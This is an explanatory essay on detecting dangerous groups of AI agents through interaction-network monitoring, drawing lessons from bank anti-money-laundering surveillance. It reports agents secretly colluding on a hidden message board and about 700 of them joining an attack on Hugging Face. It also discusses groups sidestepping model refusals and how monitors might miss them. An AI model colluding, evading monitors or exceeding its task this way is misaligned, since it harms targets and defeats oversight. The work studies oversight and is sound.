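# Monitoring networks of AI agents for dangerous concentrations of capability, and what anti-money-laundering surveillance teaches about it

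## AI agents, interaction networks and anti-money-laundering monitoring

Network monitoring of AI agents is a proposed safety measure. An overseer would record which agents send messages, work and money to which others, and would search that record for groups whose combined abilities have become dangerous, even if no member is dangerous alone. The proposal is recent and has mostly not been put into practice, but banks have done something like it for decades. The law requires them to search their customers' payments for signs of crime, and much of that crime is committed by groups that try not to look like groups. The banks' experience is the closest large-scale test of whether an observer can find a rare and uncooperative group by looking at who deals with whom.

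### Agents and the network between them

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It reads its task, picks an action (such as a web search, a command or a message), gets the result and picks the next action, until it finishes or someone stops it. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), an early study of a web forum for agents, uses goal-directed action to distinguish agents from chatbots, which answer prompts. Each agent acts on behalf of a principal, the person or organisation accountable for what it does.

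Agents hand work to one another. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, December 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of a financial report. One agent runs the job. It sends a second to find news and company filings, uses a third that specialises in extracting figures from documents, and passes the figures to a fourth that can run code and look for trends. The first agent then writes up the results. No single agent has all the skills the report needs. Shared technical standards make these hand-offs easy. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects models to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents from different makers exchange tasks.

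AI agents also pay one another, often in sums too small to be practical on a card network. Google and Visa have their own protocols for this, but x402 has by far the most traffic, according to *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026). Under x402, an agent requests something from a server, the server responds with a price, and the agent repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay. An intermediary then settles the payment in a dollar-backed digital coin on a public blockchain, with no human at a checkout. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, counted 66 million such payments from 162,882 buyers to 50,390 providers between late March and late August 2026. The payments totalled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

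All this activity forms an interaction network, a graph in which each agent is a node and each message, delegation, tool call or payment is an edge between two nodes. Analysts have to choose which interactions count as edges. Ramji and colleagues separate buyers from providers, draw an edge wherever a buyer has paid a provider within a chosen period, and weight it by the amount. An entity that both buys and sells becomes two nodes. For Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for agents, *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) instead draws an arrow from the agent that comments to the agent that wrote the post. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) gives the size of that forum's network as 17,417 nodes and 161,320 directed edges. A cluster is a set of agents that interact with each other much more than with the rest of the network. Which clusters appear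 depends on what counts as an edge, so the same agents could easily form a cluster in the graph of their messages but not in the graph of their payments.

Monitors also need to define the network's nodes carefully, because a wallet is not the same as an agent, or an agent the same as a principal. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, traced 136.7 million x402 payments on one blockchain over 280 days. In 21% of them, a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. In another 64%, payer and payee belonged to the same linked cluster of wallets. Some of that internal traffic may be ordinary bookkeeping by platforms that hold wallets for many users, but the data can't confirm this because the blockchain doesn't record who controls a payment. What looks like a busy market of agents may therefore be largely a few operators moving their own money.

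### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system able to do any task that people routinely do. In most safety research, AGI is pictured as a single model from one developer, who can test it before release. Tomašev and colleagues think it is also plausible that general capability will appear first in a network of agents, none of which is general by itself. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis.

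They argue, roughly, that agents specialise because models are good at some things and poor at others, and because the tools and control code that developers wrap around a model to make it useful in one field can make it less useful elsewhere. Cost also encourages specialisation, since few businesses will pay for the most powerful model where a cheap narrow one will do. Once common protocols let agents find and hire each other's skills, the network as a whole can do work that no single agent could. The change could be slow, as skills accumulate, or quick, if someone introduces a better orchestrator (a program that splits up jobs and picks an agent for each piece). It might also happen without an orchestrator. People could even be part of the system, doing narrow jobs while the agents set the goals. The worry is that such a system has no release date, so nobody can test it beforehand as a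 developer would, and it might exist for some time before anyone noticed.

The idea has earlier sources. Tomašev and colleagues credit Eric Drexler's 2019 account of superintelligence as a collection of separate AI services, and Gharbawi had argued for much the same route to AGI in *The gathering swarm*, a personal post on the Bank of England's staff blog. He expected early detection to be hard because the intelligence could build up in small steps. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) extends the idea to groups of agents that are each already general. The clearest case for monitoring networks as well as models comes from a theoretical paper, *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026). In its model, an operator can tip a population of agents into coordinated work by improving the routing and communication between them. The agents themselves don't change, so testing them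 individually would not detect the shift. This result comes from equations, not observations of deployed agents, but the mechanism is plausible, since firms can improve under better management without hiring anyone.

Tomašev and colleagues propose defences in four layers: rules for the market in which agents trade, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. In the monitoring layer, automated systems would look for sudden jumps in what the agents can solve together, especially where agents are also gathering resources and coordinating more. These systems would search the interaction graph for sub-graphs that may be "solidifying into an intelligence core", using a few suggested signals and alarm thresholds hidden from the agents. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods, which come from the study of human social networks, may need extending because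 agents can be copied, deleted and restarted, or can create sub-agents.

This monitoring depends heavily on the other layers. It requires a controlled market where every agent has an unforgeable identity tied to a verified legal owner and a tamper-proof log records every transaction. On x402, by contrast, anyone can offer a service and open as many wallets as they like.

Monitoring for dangerous capability concentrations is more practical than monitoring for general intelligence, because a group can do harm without being generally intelligent and there is no agreed point at which general intelligence begins. A dangerous capability concentration is a cluster of agents that can do a specified dangerous task that no member can do alone, or can do it on a scale no member could reach.

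Parts of the DeepMind paper are already out of date, including its description of most models as limited to software tasks of under three hours. That figure is a time horizon, a measure introduced in 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, at which an agent should succeed half the time. It measures difficulty rather than how long the agent takes. In March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to tell strong models apart. METR published a further update in November, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best models now complete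 tasks of about a working week, with the length doubling every 3.6 months.

This weakens the hypothesis somewhat. If a single agent can do a week's work, fewer tasks need a patchwork of agents, and a developer who tests one model will find more of the danger there. But abilities remain uneven. Faisal adds that the same models still fall short of people on work that requires judgment and has no answer key. Groups of agents should also become more capable as their members do.

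The paper's sense of timing is also out of date. Tomašev and colleagues wrote their framework for a large future network rather than for the agents of 2025. But Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that in 2026 roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had set to work separately on a cybersecurity test found each other on a secret message board and organised themselves into a hierarchy, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) says the agents could not have achieved their goals individually.

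### How banks look for laundered money

Money laundering makes criminal income look legitimate. Textbooks divide it into three stages. In placement, the money enters the financial system, for example when a drug dealer's cash is banked with the takings of a car wash. In layering, the launderer passes it through many steps and owners, such as a string of companies in different countries, so that its origin is hard to trace. In integration, it comes back as something respectable, such as a business loan or a block of flats. Real cases do not always follow this scheme. The proceeds of online fraud, for instance, are often in a bank account from the start and need no placement. The distinction is still useful because the stages leave different traces. Placement may be visible at a single account or branch, but layering runs across a network, so a bank that looks at one account at a time will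 see little of it.

Governments have set up a series of duties to counter money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries created in 1989, publishes forty Recommendations, and its member states write them into national law. A bank's duties begin when a customer opens an account. The bank checks who the customer is, who ultimately owns it if it is a company, and what sort of business to expect.

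After that comes transaction monitoring, the automated search of customer payments for signs of crime. *The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021), a study by a former head of strategic intelligence in HSBC's financial-crime team, describes the usual design. Software compares payments with supposed patterns of criminal behaviour, and sometimes with the customer's own habits, and raises an alert when something looks wrong. An investigator reads the alert and either drops it, refers it to the team responsible for knowing the customer, or files a suspicious activity report (SAR), which some countries call a suspicious transaction report. The report goes to the national financial intelligence unit, a public body that passes such reports on to the police and other agencies. Only at that stage can anyone open a criminal case.

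The parallel with agents is fairly close. Tomašev and colleagues would tie each agent to a verified owner, much as a bank identifies its customers. Their log of agent activity corresponds to the record of payments, and they want human overseers to back up the automated monitoring, with the authority to investigate and step in. A large difference is that laundered money comes from a crime, which an investigator can in principle identify. A cluster of agents with a dangerous capability may not have done anything yet, and the capability may leave no trace until somebody uses it.

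### Measuring how well a monitor works

Any monitor of this sort will miss some real cases and flag some harmless ones. Suppose a bank examines 100,000 customers, of whom 100 are laundering money, and its software produces the following (invented) results.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Laundering money | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |

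The base rate is the share of all examined cases that are real cases of what the monitor is meant to detect (here 100 of 100,000, or 0.1%). The detection rate is the share of real cases that the monitor flags (80 of 100, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags (999 of 99,900, or 1%). The false-alarm share is the share of alerts that are for harmless cases (999 of 1,079, or about 93%).

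A false-positive rate of 1% and a false-alarm share of 93% thus describe the same software on the same customers. The banking industry often calls the false-alarm share the "false-positive rate". For example, the false-positive rates of roughly 70 to 95% that Redhead gives for transaction monitoring are shares of alerts. In the statistical sense, they would mean that banks flag at least seven in ten of their innocent customers. Anyone comparing a bank's figure with one from a machine-learning paper has to check what each was divided by.

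A real bank would not know how many launderers raised no alert. The table gives that number, 20, only because the example is made up. Investigators review the alerts and learn something about whether they were right, but nobody checks the 98,921 customers without alerts to see what the software missed. Even the total volume of laundering is a guess. The usual estimate, which Redhead quotes with the warning that no one knows, is 2 to 5% of world output a year, a range more than a trillion dollars wide. A bank can therefore estimate its false-alarm share fairly well, but it can hardly estimate its detection rate.

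### The feasibility claim in six premises

To say that an overseer could find dangerous groups of agents by watching their interactions is to make several claims at once. Set out separately, they are these:

1. A group of agents can have a dangerous capability that its members lack.
2. Such a group leaves a recognisable pattern in the interaction network, one that harmless groups mostly do not share.
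3. Alerts are right often enough, or cheap enough to check, that acting on them makes sense.
4. The pattern survives when agents or their principals split up the activity or conceal it.
5. Someone sees enough of the network to find the pattern.
6. That party has reason to report what it finds, and someone can act on the report.

The claim depends on all six premises. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the rest, the chance that all were true would be about 26%. But they are not really independent. An observer who sees more of the network can work with a fainter pattern, and a monitor can tolerate more false alerts if alerts are easy to check. A premise can also be partly true, and a monitor that catches only careless groups may still be worth having.

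Banking experience is of little help with premise 1, which needs evidence from agents themselves. It is relevant to the other five, though it will not always transfer. Ling and colleagues reviewed the signs that investigators use to spot faked trading on blockchains: machine-like timing, identical or round amounts, and a single source funding many accounts. Honest agents show all of these signs because they are automated, they pay fixed prices of a fraction of a cent, and the platforms that run them commonly top up thousands of wallets from one treasury. The test that Ling and colleagues found still usable was whether the money ever reached anyone outside the payer's own cluster.

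## What makes a group of agents a dangerous concentration of capability

Premise 1 of the feasibility claim is that a group of agents can have a dangerous capability that its members lack. Testing this premise requires deciding what counts as having a capability and what it means for the members to lack it.

### The definition

An overseer starts with a written list of dangerous tasks. Each task comes with a pass mark, such as success in at least half of attempts, and a budget of money, computing power and time. A cluster of agents is a dangerous concentration of capability for one of these tasks if

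- its members, working together, reach the pass mark within the budget, and
- no member reaches it working alone with the same budget.

The overseer has to list what counts as dangerous beforehand, or the definition will shift with whatever seems worrying at the time. The test needs a pass mark because agents usually succeed at a task only some of the time. The budget matters most, because ten agents get ten attempts at a problem where one agent gets one. Without a budget, almost any group would seem to have abilities that its members lack.

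"The same budget" is hard to define because it can cover several resources. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, separates six: the text a model generates while reasoning, all the text it reads and writes, money, time, the number of independent attempts, and calls to outside tools. A group and a single agent can hardly be matched on all six, so experimenters should declare in advance which ones they will match. A group is then credited with a gain only if it outperforms a single-agent method that used at least as much of the declared resources. A single-agent method that did as well as the group and used no more of those resources is enough to rule a gain out.

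Tomašev and colleagues propose a similar test for patchwork AGI. They look for what they call collective capability signatures, meaning that a network routinely solves tasks that none of its agents can solve alone. They also want this to hold across many kinds of thinking, whereas a group counts as a dangerous concentration if it holds for just one task from the list.

Many copies of one able agent are not a concentration in this sense. A thousand copies of an agent that can write a convincing fraudulent email are a bigger problem than one, but one copy already has the capability. Where scale is itself the danger, the overseer can include it in the definition of the task, such as defrauding 10,000 people in a day. A thousand copies would then count as a concentration, because one copy would run out of time. But a developer can roughly predict what a thousand copies will do by testing one,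 and can't do this for a thousand agents with different skills.

Money and computing power can also buy capability, but they are not the same thing, and an agent with a large balance may have no use for the money. Wealth could still be a by-product of the coordination that an overseer cares about. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* presents a theoretical model in which agents meet in pairs and each either goes ahead or gives way. Pairs that take opposite roles earn 4 each on average, compared with 2.5 at the equilibrium where each agent chooses at random, so populations that settle into roles grow richer. In practice, wealth could equally come from one agent with a good product.

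Collusion, finally, is secret cooperation against the rules or against the interests of the agents' principals. Two pricing agents that agree to keep a price high are colluding, but either could have set that price alone, so the harm comes from the agreement. A group can also acquire a dangerous capability without colluding, if its agents openly follow an orchestrator's instructions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have both colluded and acquired a dangerous capability as a group. The investigators concluded that none of them could have succeeded alone, though this is not quite the same as testing one agent with the whole group's budget.

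### Abilities that exist only in combination

The logical core of premise 1 is easy to prove. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) models an AI system as a set of capabilities and a set of rules for combining them. Each rule has the form "if all of these capabilities are present, then those become available too". Mathematicians call this structure a directed hypergraph. Unlike an arrow in an ordinary graph, which starts from one point, an arrow in a hypergraph can start from several, and it applies only when all of them are present.

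The main tool is the closure, which is the set of all capabilities an agent can eventually reach from those it starts with. To compute it, one adds the results of every rule whose conditions are met, repeats this with the larger set, and stops when nothing new appears. Spera's running example is a trip to Paris. The agent starts out able to interpret a request and look up the customer's profile. In the first round, it gains flight search, hotel search and visa checks. These and the profile let it optimise prices, which leads to bookings, then to insurance, and in the fifth round to a discounted package that requires the flight, the hotel and the insurance.

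An agent is safe, in this framework, if its closure contains nothing on a list of forbidden capabilities. Suppose the only rule is that capabilities *p* and *q* together give *f*, which is forbidden. An agent with only *p* is safe because the rule doesn't apply and its closure is just *p*. Another agent with only *q* is safe for the same reason. Together the two agents have both *p* and *q*, so they can reach *f*. Testing each agent separately would miss this, however thorough the tests.

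An ordinary capability graph can't represent the example. An arrow from *p* to *f* means that *p* alone is enough for *f*. Since *p* and *q* are each safe alone, neither has a path to *f*, and so an agent with both has no path to *f* either. In the graph, two agents together can reach only what one or the other can reach alone, so two safe agents always appear to be a safe pair. One can get around this by adding an artificial point that stands for "*p* and *q*", as Spera acknowledges, but whoever adds it must already know that the combination matters.

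An overseer may still be able to find dangerous groups in an interaction network, even though it also consists of pairwise edges. Spera's graph shows which capability leads to which, while an interaction network shows which agent deals with which. An overseer could see that the agent with *p* is exchanging messages with the agent with *q*, but to recognize *p* and *q* as a dangerous pair, it would also need to know what each agent can do and which abilities combine. Spera takes the combination rules as given and leaves learning them from data as an open problem, which probably accounts for most of the practical difficulty.

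If the rules are known, checking a particular group takes little computation, because the time needed to compute a closure grows in proportion to the size of the rulebook. Spera proves that detecting whether any capability arises only through a joint rule is P-complete, which means that a computer can do it quickly but probably can't do it much faster by dividing the work among many processors. Spera also claims that recognising a *minimal* unsafe set (one that becomes safe if any single capability is removed) is coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast method is likely to exist. This appears to be wrong, because it is enough to compute the closure once for the whole set and once with each capability left out. For a set of 20 capabilities, that takes 21 runs. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can take far longer because there can be so many of them. If a dangerous task has 20 necessary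 steps and two ways to do each, there are over a million.

The three-capability example is also a counterexample to another of the paper's theorems, that new capabilities bring diminishing returns. Adding *p* to an agent with no capabilities yields one capability, while adding it to an agent that already has *q* yields two, *p* and *f*. The error matters because increasing returns are the reason to worry about concentrations. The agent that completes a dangerous set may look no more remarkable than the ones that joined before it.

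The counterexample is deliberately minimal, and Spera says the underlying mathematics is old. Logicians have long known that separately harmless facts can jointly imply something new, and security engineers have long worried about harmless permissions that add up to a harmful one. Spera works at an AI company, Minerva CQ, and has a provisional patent on the methods. This creates a commercial interest in the view that existing safety checks are inadequate, but it doesn't affect the three-capability proof, which is correct.

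Spera looked for this structure in 900 records of AI systems using several tools, drawn from two public benchmarks, and found at least one joint dependency in 42.6% of them (47.4% in one benchmark and 36.5% in the other). An automated rule identified many of the dependencies, though two people who labelled a tenth of the records agreed with each other fairly well. A replication on two further datasets was still pending. The figure supports the claim that tools often need each other's results. It doesn't estimate how often agents become dangerous together, because the dependencies are between tools rather than agents and the tasks are ordinary.

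In *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. Among 13,598 skills that had passed a marketplace's security review, they found 612 combinations that an outsider could exploit when installed together in one agent. The attacks worked 79% of the time on average across nine pairings of agent software and language model. Here too the parts sit inside one agent, but the study shows harmless parts making a harmful whole in marketplace skills, not just in a three-point diagram.

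A dangerous combination needs compatible parts, but the same study suggests that searching for compatibility alone would work poorly. When Li and colleagues selected combinations only by whether the skills connected in the graph, 18% were exploitable with one of the models. When they used their full method, which also checks whether data could really pass along the chain during a plausible task, 86% were.

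### Whether groups beat their best member

In Spera's framework, adding an agent to a group can never make the group less capable, because the closure of a set always includes the closures of its subsets. Real groups can lose capability as they grow, because agents misunderstand each other, repeat each other's work, talk capable agents out of correct answers and use much of their budget on messages. So whether a group can do what its members can't do alone is an empirical question.

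Much of the apparent evidence that groups of agents outperform single models comes from unfair comparisons. Researchers often compare a team of agents, which may make dozens of calls to a model, with a single answer from the same model. A fairer baseline is self-consistency, in which one model answers the question several times and the most common answer is used. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed 516 group configurations from nine published studies. The group beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the single model could answer repeatedly or had some other stronger sampled baseline. Across the 474 comparisons with repeated-answer or resource-matched baselines, the groups scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average and failed to beat the baseline in 74% of cases. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these figures probably make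 groups look worse than the whole literature would.

Other recent studies mostly found the same. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that automatically designed groups consistently did worse than self-consistency while costing up to ten times as much. In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team with two to three times the computing power of a single agent only matched its score of 73.9%. But *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found small gains over self-consistency with about the same computing power on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Debate, in which agents read each other's answers and revise their own, gained 1.3 points, and a method that passes answers through layers of different models gained 2.7.

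Most of these tests consist of exam questions, where there is little work to divide. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used tasks that require an agent to take many steps and respond to results. It compared single agents with four kinds of group: agents that work separately and pool their output, agents under an orchestrator, agents that debate as equals, and a hybrid of the last two. The study tested nine models, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six benchmarks, for 260 configurations. Groups and single agents had the same total number of steps.

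On average, groups did 0.3% worse than single agents, but results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, single agents succeeded 34.9% of the time and groups with an orchestrator 63.1%, a relative improvement of 80.8%. On a planning task in Minecraft, single agents succeeded 56.8% of the time and groups of separate agents 17.0%, which is 70% worse. Even the best kind of group did 39% worse than a single agent on that task. On software engineering, every kind of group did slightly worse than a single agent.

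Logs of the runs help explain the difference. A financial question splits into separate parts, so one agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. In the Minecraft task, a single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and crafted the object. The group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, so only the third had necessary work. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) describes the same pattern in earlier research, where teams tend to help when work can proceed in parallel and to hurt when each step depends on the one before.

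Kim and colleagues also estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is only a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explains well under half of the variation in results. Groups can also do worse than single agents below the threshold. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, single agents succeeded 34% of the time, and groups with an orchestrator still did 19% worse.

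The financial result shows how much the definition depends on its budget clause. Suppose financial analysis were on the dangerous list with a pass mark of 50%. The average single agent would fail and the average group with an orchestrator would pass. But Kim and colleagues put the overhead of such groups at 285%, which means they use nearly four times the compute of a single agent. With that much compute, a single agent could make three attempts. If its failures were random, and someone could tell a good answer from a bad one, three attempts would produce a good answer about 72% of the time. If it failed because certain questions were beyond it, more attempts wouldn't help, and the group would have a capability its members lack. Average success rates can't distinguish these cases, so an evaluator would have to run the same agent on the same task many times.

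### What lets a group do more

The definition compares a group with its best member, which is a stricter test than comparing it with the average member. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with teams of four different models that discussed each question for four rounds and then voted. They used 100 questions from each of five benchmarks, and in some runs they told the team which member was strongest on each question.

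| Benchmark | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78% | 76% | 83% |
| SimpleQA | 52% | 51% | 60% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (text only) | 29% | 28% | 36% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% |

Pappu and colleagues present their results as a failure of teams, with losses of up to 41.1% relative to an ideal that always picks a member with the right answer, if there is one. Compared with the best single model, teams left to themselves did slightly worse on four benchmarks and much worse on the fifth, while teams that knew which member to listen to did better on four of the five. Each benchmark had 100 questions, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

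This is more worrying than the paper's title suggests. At least one of the four models had the right answer considerably more often than any single model did, but the group had no way of knowing whose answer to use. In separate experiments on ranking tasks, Pappu and colleagues found that agents tended to compromise between expert and inexpert opinions, and that larger teams fell further behind their expert. An orchestrator that tracks what each agent is good at could provide a way to choose between their answers. The four-model experiment did not include one, but it gives some support to the suggestion by Tomašev and colleagues that a better orchestrator could suddenly raise a network's ability.

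Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives three conditions under which communication can help: the agents hold different information, they have an outside check (such as software that tests whether code runs), or they are different models that make different mistakes. The first condition has a simple mathematical basis. If every agent has the same evidence, nothing they say to each other can contain more information about the right answer than that evidence does. Discussion may still help a model use the evidence it has, but letting one model think for longer may also do this.

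Information can also be useless until agents combine it. Suppose three agents each hold one random binary digit, and the task is to say whether the sum of the digits is odd or even. Two agents who share their digits can still only guess, so all three must share to work out the answer. Spera's rule has the same structure, because *p* and *q* give *f* only together.

But a group of agents may hold all the information it needs and still fail to combine it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, a choice between four candidates. All five saw clues that favoured the wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six further clues that pointed to the right one. After a debate the group was right 18% of the time, compared with 8% for a vote without discussion and 25% for picking at random. A single copy with all the clues was right 93% of the time. The agents mostly failed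 to share what they knew, and every agent mentioned all its private clues in only 6% of cases. The model is small and old, and stronger models may be much better at this.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tests whether a group can coordinate without being told how. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each guessed a number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The copies couldn't communicate and weren't told how many others there were. The only feedback after each round was whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten react in the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they do better by adopting different roles.

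Riedl ran 600 such games under three sets of instructions and measured synergy, meaning information about what the group will do next that is available from several agents jointly but from none of them alone. Synergy appeared under all three sets. When each agent had a distinct persona and was told to think about what the others might do, the agents also settled into stable, complementary roles. Neither synergy nor similarity between agents predicted success by itself, but the two together did. Overall success rates didn't differ significantly between the instructions. The study doesn't test whether a group beats a single agent, as Riedl states, and a single agent would find this game trivial.

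So the study is weak evidence for premise 1, but it is relevant to monitoring. The agents coordinated through a shared signal without exchanging messages, and a graph with an edge for each message would show them as ten unconnected points.

Premise 1 seems true, but for a narrower range of groups than the patchwork hypothesis might suggest. Most groups of similar agents are no better than one of them with the same budget. The plausible exceptions are groups whose members have different information, tools or strengths, and which work on a task that divides well, with something routing each piece to the right member. Kim, Pappu and Riedl and their colleagues tested no group larger than 15 and no dangerous task, while the Hugging Face attack involved about 700 agents. Results from small teams answering exam questions may not generalize well to groups of that size.

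### Hard cases

If a firm runs several hundred coding agents that are copies of one model with the same tools, they finish sooner than one agent would but can do little that one agent couldn't. Writing ordinary software also isn't on the list of dangerous capabilities. A security company is a harder case. Its agents may specialise in different parts of testing clients' networks, and together they may be able to break into a network that none of them could break into alone. Under the definition, this is a dangerous concentration even though every client has agreed to the test.

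That seems the right result, because the ability is real and someone could steal or misdirect it. But a dangerous concentration is then a reason to ask who controls the agents, and not necessarily a reason to stop them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those that several organisations share under agreed rules and those in open environments with no central authority. The security company governs all its agents, so it can inspect or shut down the whole group. Flagging that group is correct if the overseer is looking for capability, but a false alarm if it is looking for misuse. The overseer has to choose between these targets before anyone can estimate how many alerts are false.

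Tomašev and colleagues count a group that includes people as patchwork AGI only if the agents set the goals, because agents and humans together can already do whatever humans can. Who sets the goals matters less for dangerous capability. Suppose that a group of agents can plan a dangerous project but needs a human specialist for one step in the real world. The group can do the task only if the specialist is a member. If the specialist could do the whole task alone for the same cost, the danger comes from the specialist rather than from a concentration of capability. The specialist may appear in a log of the agents' interactions only as a payment to a contractor, or not at all, so an overseer might evaluate only the agents and find the group harmless.

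The definition concerns what a group can do, so a group that has never attempted a dangerous task may still qualify. But it covers only clusters, whose members already deal mostly with each other. Without that limit, the entire internet could count as a group. For each ability that a dangerous task requires, some agent on the internet probably has it, so Spera's closure of the entire internet would contain every forbidden capability. Overseers should bear in mind that strangers could combine their abilities, but they cannot treat all strangers as a group.

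Even in a cluster, the monitoring that Tomašev and colleagues propose would detect only abilities that the group has already shown. Finding the rest would require testing the group as a whole, by giving copies of all its members the dangerous task, or a harmless substitute, in a closed environment. Developers test single models this way. It would be much harder to test a group whose members belong to different owners and change from day to day, and the copies might not behave as the originals do after months of working together.

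### When one model is enough

The most serious objection to monitoring networks for dangerous capability is that premise 1 is true but matters little, because a single model may already be able to do the dangerous thing. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over a well-protected simulated company network without help in every completed run. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the model's safeguards were off, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. But the result is a clear example of one model doing a task that might once have seemed to need a team.

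For such a task, a group that includes this model is not a dangerous concentration, because the model passes alone. The group is just as dangerous, but the definition covers only dangers that an overseer can't discover without looking at groups. The institute found the ability by testing the model directly, and monitoring who it exchanged messages with would have added nothing.

The more of the danger comes from agents acting alone, the more a network monitor would miss. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of expected harm comes from lone agents and 30% from groups, and that the monitor catches 80% of the dangerous groups. It would catch 24% of the total expected harm, and even a perfect monitor could catch no more than 30%. Nobody knows the true split, and it will differ between tasks. Breaking into one network may need only one strong agent, while a large fraud campaign also needs accounts,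 victims and ways to move money.

As individual agents improve, they can do more of any fixed list of tasks alone. This fits the estimate by Kim and colleagues that groups stop offering an advantage once a single agent is good enough. But the list of tasks isn't fixed, and groups of better agents may manage tasks that the best single model still can't. Whether groups will stay ahead in this way is uncertain, since the experiments have mostly used older models on tasks that a single agent could at least attempt.

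Access matters as well as ability. Developers test the strongest models most closely and are most likely to restrict them. Someone who can't use those models, or whose requests they refuse, might try to get the same result by using several weaker models or by giving a guarded model only harmless-looking pieces of the job. An evaluator should therefore judge what each member can do with its safeguards on, as people would actually use it. A model that could do the whole task but reliably refuses then counts as unable, and a group that gets around the refusal counts as a concentration. The UK institute ran its test with safeguards off, so the results don't show how often groups would get around refusals.

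A network monitor could see some activity by a dangerous agent working alone, because its tool calls, computer rentals and payments can each be an edge in the network. But an overseer searching for clusters would see one agent using ordinary services, as thousands of harmless agents do. To catch it, the overseer would have to monitor what that agent does or test the model behind it.

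## How graph analysis finds laundering networks

Premise 2 of the feasibility claim is that a dangerous group leaves a recognisable pattern in the interaction network that most harmless groups do not. Researchers have tested a similar premise for money laundering, using graphs in which each account is a node and each payment is an arrow with an amount and a date.

### Why rules about single accounts miss groups

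Suppose a fraudster wants to move $45,000 from account A to account E without a direct payment between them. The fraudster recruits five people and sends each of them $9,000. Each keeps $200 and sends the other $8,800 to E, which receives $44,000 in all. Investigators call such helpers money mules, or smurfs if their job is to break up a large sum. Researchers call the pattern a scatter-gather.

A bank might flag any transfer above $10,000 and also add up the payments between each pair of accounts, in case someone splits a large transfer. Neither rule would raise an alert here, because no pair of accounts exchanges more than $9,000. Deprez, Baesens and colleagues (2025), in *GARG-AML Against Smurfing*, point out that banks' rules often check each counterparty separately and so miss a total spread over several. The bank could add up everything that leaves A, but a low limit on that total would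 flag every employer on payday. Five payments from A ending up in the same place reveal the scheme, but nobody can see that pattern by looking at one account.

*Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (Altman, Blanuša and colleagues, 2023) uses eight such patterns. In a fan-out, one account pays several others, and in a fan-in, several accounts pay one. A cycle returns the money to the account where it started. Scatter-gather is a fan-out followed by a fan-in through the same intermediaries, while gather-scatter collects money in one account and then spreads it out. The other three are a chain of accounts that never returns to its start, a set of accounts paying another set, and two such set-to-set payments in a row.

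Most of these shapes are also common in honest finance. Ye, Laxman and colleagues (2026) note in *Blazing AML* that fan-in and fan-out are ordinary account activity. A shop takes money from many customers, and an employer pays many workers. Even a scatter-gather can be harmless, as when a company pays five employees who all buy electricity from the same supplier. But those employees spend only a small part of their wages on electricity, while the mules pass on 98% of what they receive.

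### Searching for known patterns

The most direct method is to describe a pattern and have a computer find every instance of it. This is hard because, as Ye and colleagues explain, laundering patterns vary in both shape and timing. A scatter-gather may pass money through three mules or thirty. Each mule has to receive money before sending it on, but the payments can otherwise occur in any order. With five mules, there are ten payments and 113,400 possible orders. A program that looked for exact copies of a template would need a separate template for each order, and many more for six mules.

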